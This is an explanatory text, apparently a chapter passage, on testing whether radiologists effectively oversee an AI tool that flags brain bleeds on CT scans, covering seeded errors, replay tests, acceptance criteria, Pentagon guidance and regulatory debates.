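Seeded errors should stay rare in live work, because reviewers who keep finding them will probably become more suspicious, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform. Seeding one error a day among 214 flagged scans hardly changes the mix of scans and produces 29 results in about a month.

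### Seeding errors in live care

The case for seeding errors in live work is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. A radiologist in a simulator knows that every scan is an exercise, and no emergency doctor is calling her. Leaving oversight untested also puts patients at risk, because they may depend on a safeguard that doesn't work.

However, the tester must never change a current patient's rating for a test, even if somebody plans to correct it a minute later. The archived scan needs a test identity, and the software must stop the scan's report from reaching the emergency department, the bed system or the hospital's statistics. The hospital should test this barrier with dummy reports before it seeds the first error.

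Reading each seeded scan still takes six minutes that could go to a real patient. The software should therefore withdraw unread seeded scans whenever an urgent scan is waiting or the queue exceeds a set length. The live test then won't cover the busiest hours, so the hospital has to simulate them.

Seeding also deceives staff. The hospital can reduce the deception by agreeing the programme with radiologists in advance, telling them that test scans will appear but not which ones, and revealing each one as soon as they have reported it. Some will then search more carefully, which is good for patients but makes the test slightly less representative. Managers shouldn't use individual results to punish anyone, because radiologists who fear the test might object to every doubtful scan, which would change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure.

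The hospital should also protect the privacy of patients whose old scans become test cases by removing their identifying details and obtaining whatever permission its privacy rules require. If it can't meet these conditions, it should use a simulator during normal shifts and accept less realistic results.

### The AI alone, the person alone and both together

Catching seeded errors shows that reviewers can detect mistakes, but they may also introduce new ones. To find the overall effect, the hospital can compare the tool alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with the tool on the same scans. Each comparison answers a different question:

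- Both together against the tool alone: does human oversight reduce the tool's errors?
- Both together against radiologists alone: should the hospital use the tool at all?
- Both together against whichever does better alone: can the hospital claim synergy?

The hospital can't take the answers for granted, since the meta-analyses found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) found a similar problem in a simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone filmed the roads ahead, and a person or an AI judged whether each road was clear. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain.

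The researchers changed how the AI and the person shared the work while keeping their technical performance constant. Some arrangements performed outside the range between the AI alone and the person alone. Apparently harmless changes, such as a larger map, also strongly affected how some arrangements compared. The "people" in the simulation followed simple rules, such as trusting the AI a little more after each correct decision, so the results can't predict how real operators behave. The results do support testing the whole arrangement where people will use it.

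In the CT service, each radiologist could read the same scans with and without the tool, several weeks apart and in a varied order. Engineers can test the tool alone by running it on the same scans, with no extra reading by radiologists. A panel that hasn't seen the tool's ratings should establish the right diagnosis from follow-up scans and patient records.

Such a study must be large because errors are rare. If the error rate is 3% without the tool and 2% with it, the hospital needs about 3,800 scans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool reduces that number. So does including more scans with bleeds, although radiologists may then search more carefully than usual. The hospital should also count missed bleeds and false alarms separately, because the overall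 error rate could fall while more patients with bleeds go untreated.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies meant to establish more rigorous baselines for people who make judgments with help from an AI that is usually right. Without a baseline, a hospital might credit oversight with results that the AI would have achieved alone.

### Replaying cases with the human input changed

Software can also ignore the input of a reviewer who performs well. To check for this, engineers copy the service to a computer isolated from live systems, load logged cases, change the radiologist's input in each one, and rerun the combination rule. Her input was pivotal in every case where the outcome changes.

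If the engineers change the radiologist's "agree" to "disagree" in 1,000 cases, all 1,000 reports should change if her answer is binding, and none will change if the software only logs it. In the example where nine models gave 0.7 and the software took a mean, reversing her score would not change the report either. This test takes no new work from radiologists, so the hospital can repeat it after every software update.

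Reversing inputs measures how much power the radiologist has, but she may not use it. A reviewer who always agrees with the tool could be pivotal in every case and still change no outcomes. To measure how much of her power she uses, the engineers can replace all her inputs with "agree" and compare the results with what actually happened. In the example where reviewers fixed 11 errors a day and wrongly overruled 10 correct results, this comparison would show that they changed 21 of 214 outcomes, or about 10%, and the known diagnoses would show that these changes left only one more result correct.

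Engineers can also use the replay to test timing, by entering the same objection one, five and 15 minutes later to find when it no longer changes what the emergency department sees. They can't replay what a doctor would have done with that information, so the replay measures the objection's effect on the system's output but not on the patient's health.

Rerunning a case with an altered input also requires complete logs. If the hospital didn't record the tool's version or the order of the inputs, the engineers may reproduce a different case from the one that occurred. A language model can also give different outputs for the same input. The engineers should therefore rerun unchanged cases several times to measure this variation, and attribute only differences beyond it to the altered input.

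### Acceptance criteria

The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because almost any outcome can look satisfactory afterwards. The CT service could use five criteria:

1. Influence: when engineers replay 1,000 logged "clear" ratings with a radiologist's finding of "bleed", the report changes every time.
2. Detection: reviewers catch at least 87 of 100 seeded errors and meet a separate target for thin bleeds.
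3. False rejections: in the same test, reviewers reject no more than 10% of right results.
4. Benefit: radiologists with the tool miss fewer bleeds than the tool alone, and no more than radiologists alone.
5. Decline: when testers make the tool less accurate on one scanner in a simulation, somebody notices and suspends it for that scanner within a day.

The fifth criterion is included because most physicians in the heart-sound study didn't notice that their AI had become much worse. The figures are examples, and a hospital could justify others. The EDPS also includes fairness in its definition of effective oversight, so the hospital should test enough cases from each patient group to check that the results hold across groups.

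### The Pentagon's test guidance

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published guidance on testing AI, which consists of frameworks for testing the model, human-systems integration (HSI), systems integration and operational use (CDAO, 2024). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the HSI framework. The framework's thirteen concepts follow the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a decision-making model familiar in the US military. The table adapts each concept to the CT service.

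| Stage | Concept | Possible test in the CT service |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Radiologists predict how the tool will rate ten new scans |
| | Boundary awareness | They name the kinds of scan the tool can't handle |
| | Situational awareness | A tester pauses a simulated shift and asks which urgent scans are waiting |
| | Objectivity of information | Compare the displayed probabilities with actual diagnoses |
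| | Utility of information | Check whether the tool's marks help radiologists find bleeds |
| | Interpretability of information | Ask what "30%" means during a simulated rush |
| | Explainable AI | Compare decisions with and without explanations |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Compare how often radiologists accept results with how often these are right |
| | Emergence | Let staff and software run a simulated night freely and look for unexpected behaviour |
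| | Workload | Measure it on an ordinary night and in a simulated emergency |
| Act | Function allocation | Review the reasons for giving each task to a person or the tool |
| | Usability | Time an override |
| | Training quality | Test ordinary night staff after their training |

The framework recommends behavioural tests and benchmarks, surveys, and interviews with users. Testers should connect the results to outcomes, for example by measuring how explanations affect decisions and mission success. They should not rely on self-reports alone to measure situational awareness, and should leave it out of the test plan if they won't have the resources to measure it properly. The framework's designers found no ready-made measures for explainable AI or emergence.

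To assess training, testers should use representative members of the armed forces, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A supplier's radiologist may override a result in five seconds because she has practised for a year. The upper Human Readiness Levels also require tests with representative users.

The guidebook, published in February 2025, makes these tests part of a wider programme. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can matter. Testers should therefore join at the start of development, help make requirements testable, and have users try early versions. Once the system is in service, testers and users should set performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The Department of Defense also recommends evaluating users again at this stage, since they often become less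 engaged as AI takes over their tasks.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), a companion volume, extended the guidance to systems that act with little or no operator involvement. Testers of these systems can rely less on a person to catch a failure.

The thirteen concepts help diagnose why oversight fails, but they have no pass marks. Radiologists might also do well on most of them and still miss too many bleeds, so the hospital needs the outcome tests too.

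### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators face the same choice between checking what an oversight arrangement contains and measuring what it achieves. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14.

An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias and trained her adequately, and that a stop button exists. This is quick, familiar and cheap, but an organisation can complete the list without reducing any risk. The list could also grow without end, because it might cover the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and many other details. It is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new one.

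In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct results accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. These tests provide direct evidence but take money, time and expertise in studying people. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and may no longer hold after a system update or a change of staff. Reliable conclusions about a design often require several studies.

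Some requirements are hard to measure with either approach. Definitions of fairness can conflict, so an auditor has to choose one before counting unfair results. "Remaining aware" of automation bias is hard to measure because it is a state of mind. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its design after the fact as the best possible. Small firms may avoid useful AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

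They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That may not be enough, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The logging set-up could pass all three checks above if its radiologists had completed a course and its tool had a stop button. For high-risk uses, a short replay and a seeded-error test should probably be compulsory even when the system passes every check. A supplier could publish a test kit so that small hospitals don't have to design their own.

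This position paper includes no trial of either approach. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports similar ideas from a research seminar, including combining quantitative and qualitative methods and measuring long-term performance. The participants concluded that organisations can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, so a single test before launch would not be enough.

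### Green's case against relying on oversight policies

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2021), Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion from weak evidence: because people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, he argues, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output, without having to explain why it uses the algorithm at all. The official may also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

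Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the evidence mixed. Training and confidence scores have helped overseers in some studies, but not consistently. In certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when the system narrowed the options and the person chose among them. On this view, failures are a reason to find out which conditions make oversight effective, and the tests described here are one way to do so.

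Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that human oversight under Article 14 doesn't excuse a bad system. Suppliers must separately meet requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain. This answers Green's criticism only if regulators enforce those other requirements. A supplier that relies on radiologists to catch errors it could have prevented has the same incentive as the agencies he criticises.

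An institution can't prove that oversight works before anyone has used it, and demanding full proof could delay a tool that would save lives. The hospital can avoid much of this problem by first running the tool silently, with results visible only to the testers, and then introducing it in stages. The MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, shows that researchers can rigorously test a combination of people and AI. Few hospitals could afford a trial of that size, but several could share one and then run smaller local checks.

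Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, and his evidence predates current AI systems. His demand for evidence still makes sense for hospitals, since a patient in an emergency can't choose which tool reads her scan. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad to settle whether a particular team can, so a hospital that has tested its team can rely on the results instead.

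### After a failed test

A test has little value if the hospital carries on as before after failing it. The right response depends on which result failed.

| Result | Likely fault | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the human input doesn't change the outcome | The combination rule or the link to other systems | Stop describing the arrangement as oversight, and hold "clear" results until engineers repair it |
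| Low sensitivity | Too little time, poor cues or insufficient skill | Improve these and retest with new cases |
| High criterion with good sensitivity | Penalties, quotas or an awkward override | Remove them before retraining anyone |
| No improvement over the tool alone | The person adds nothing, or her new errors cancel out her corrections | Stop counting her as a safeguard, and restrict the tool unless it is safe without her |
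| Worse than radiologists alone | The tool misleads them | Withdraw the tool or change how they use it |

Until a repair passes a new test, the hospital needs a safeguard, such as having radiologists read every affected scan without the tool. If reviewers missed most of the seeded thin bleeds in March, they may also have missed real ones in February, so a second radiologist should reread a sample of February's scans.

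The repair may be the supplier's job, the hospital's or both. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias applies only to suppliers. Yet the bias also depends on motivation, workload and other conditions that the deployer controls. If a hospital fails a test because its night shift is overworked, another warning message from the supplier won't solve the problem. The contract should state who investigates a failure, who pays for the repair and who can suspend the tool in the meantime.

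The hospital must also not keep repeating the test until the team passes. A team that catches only 90% of errors has about a 5% chance of scoring 29 out of 29, but if it can try five times, its chance of passing at least once is about 21%. Each retest should therefore follow a documented change, use new seeded errors, and be published alongside the earlier failures.
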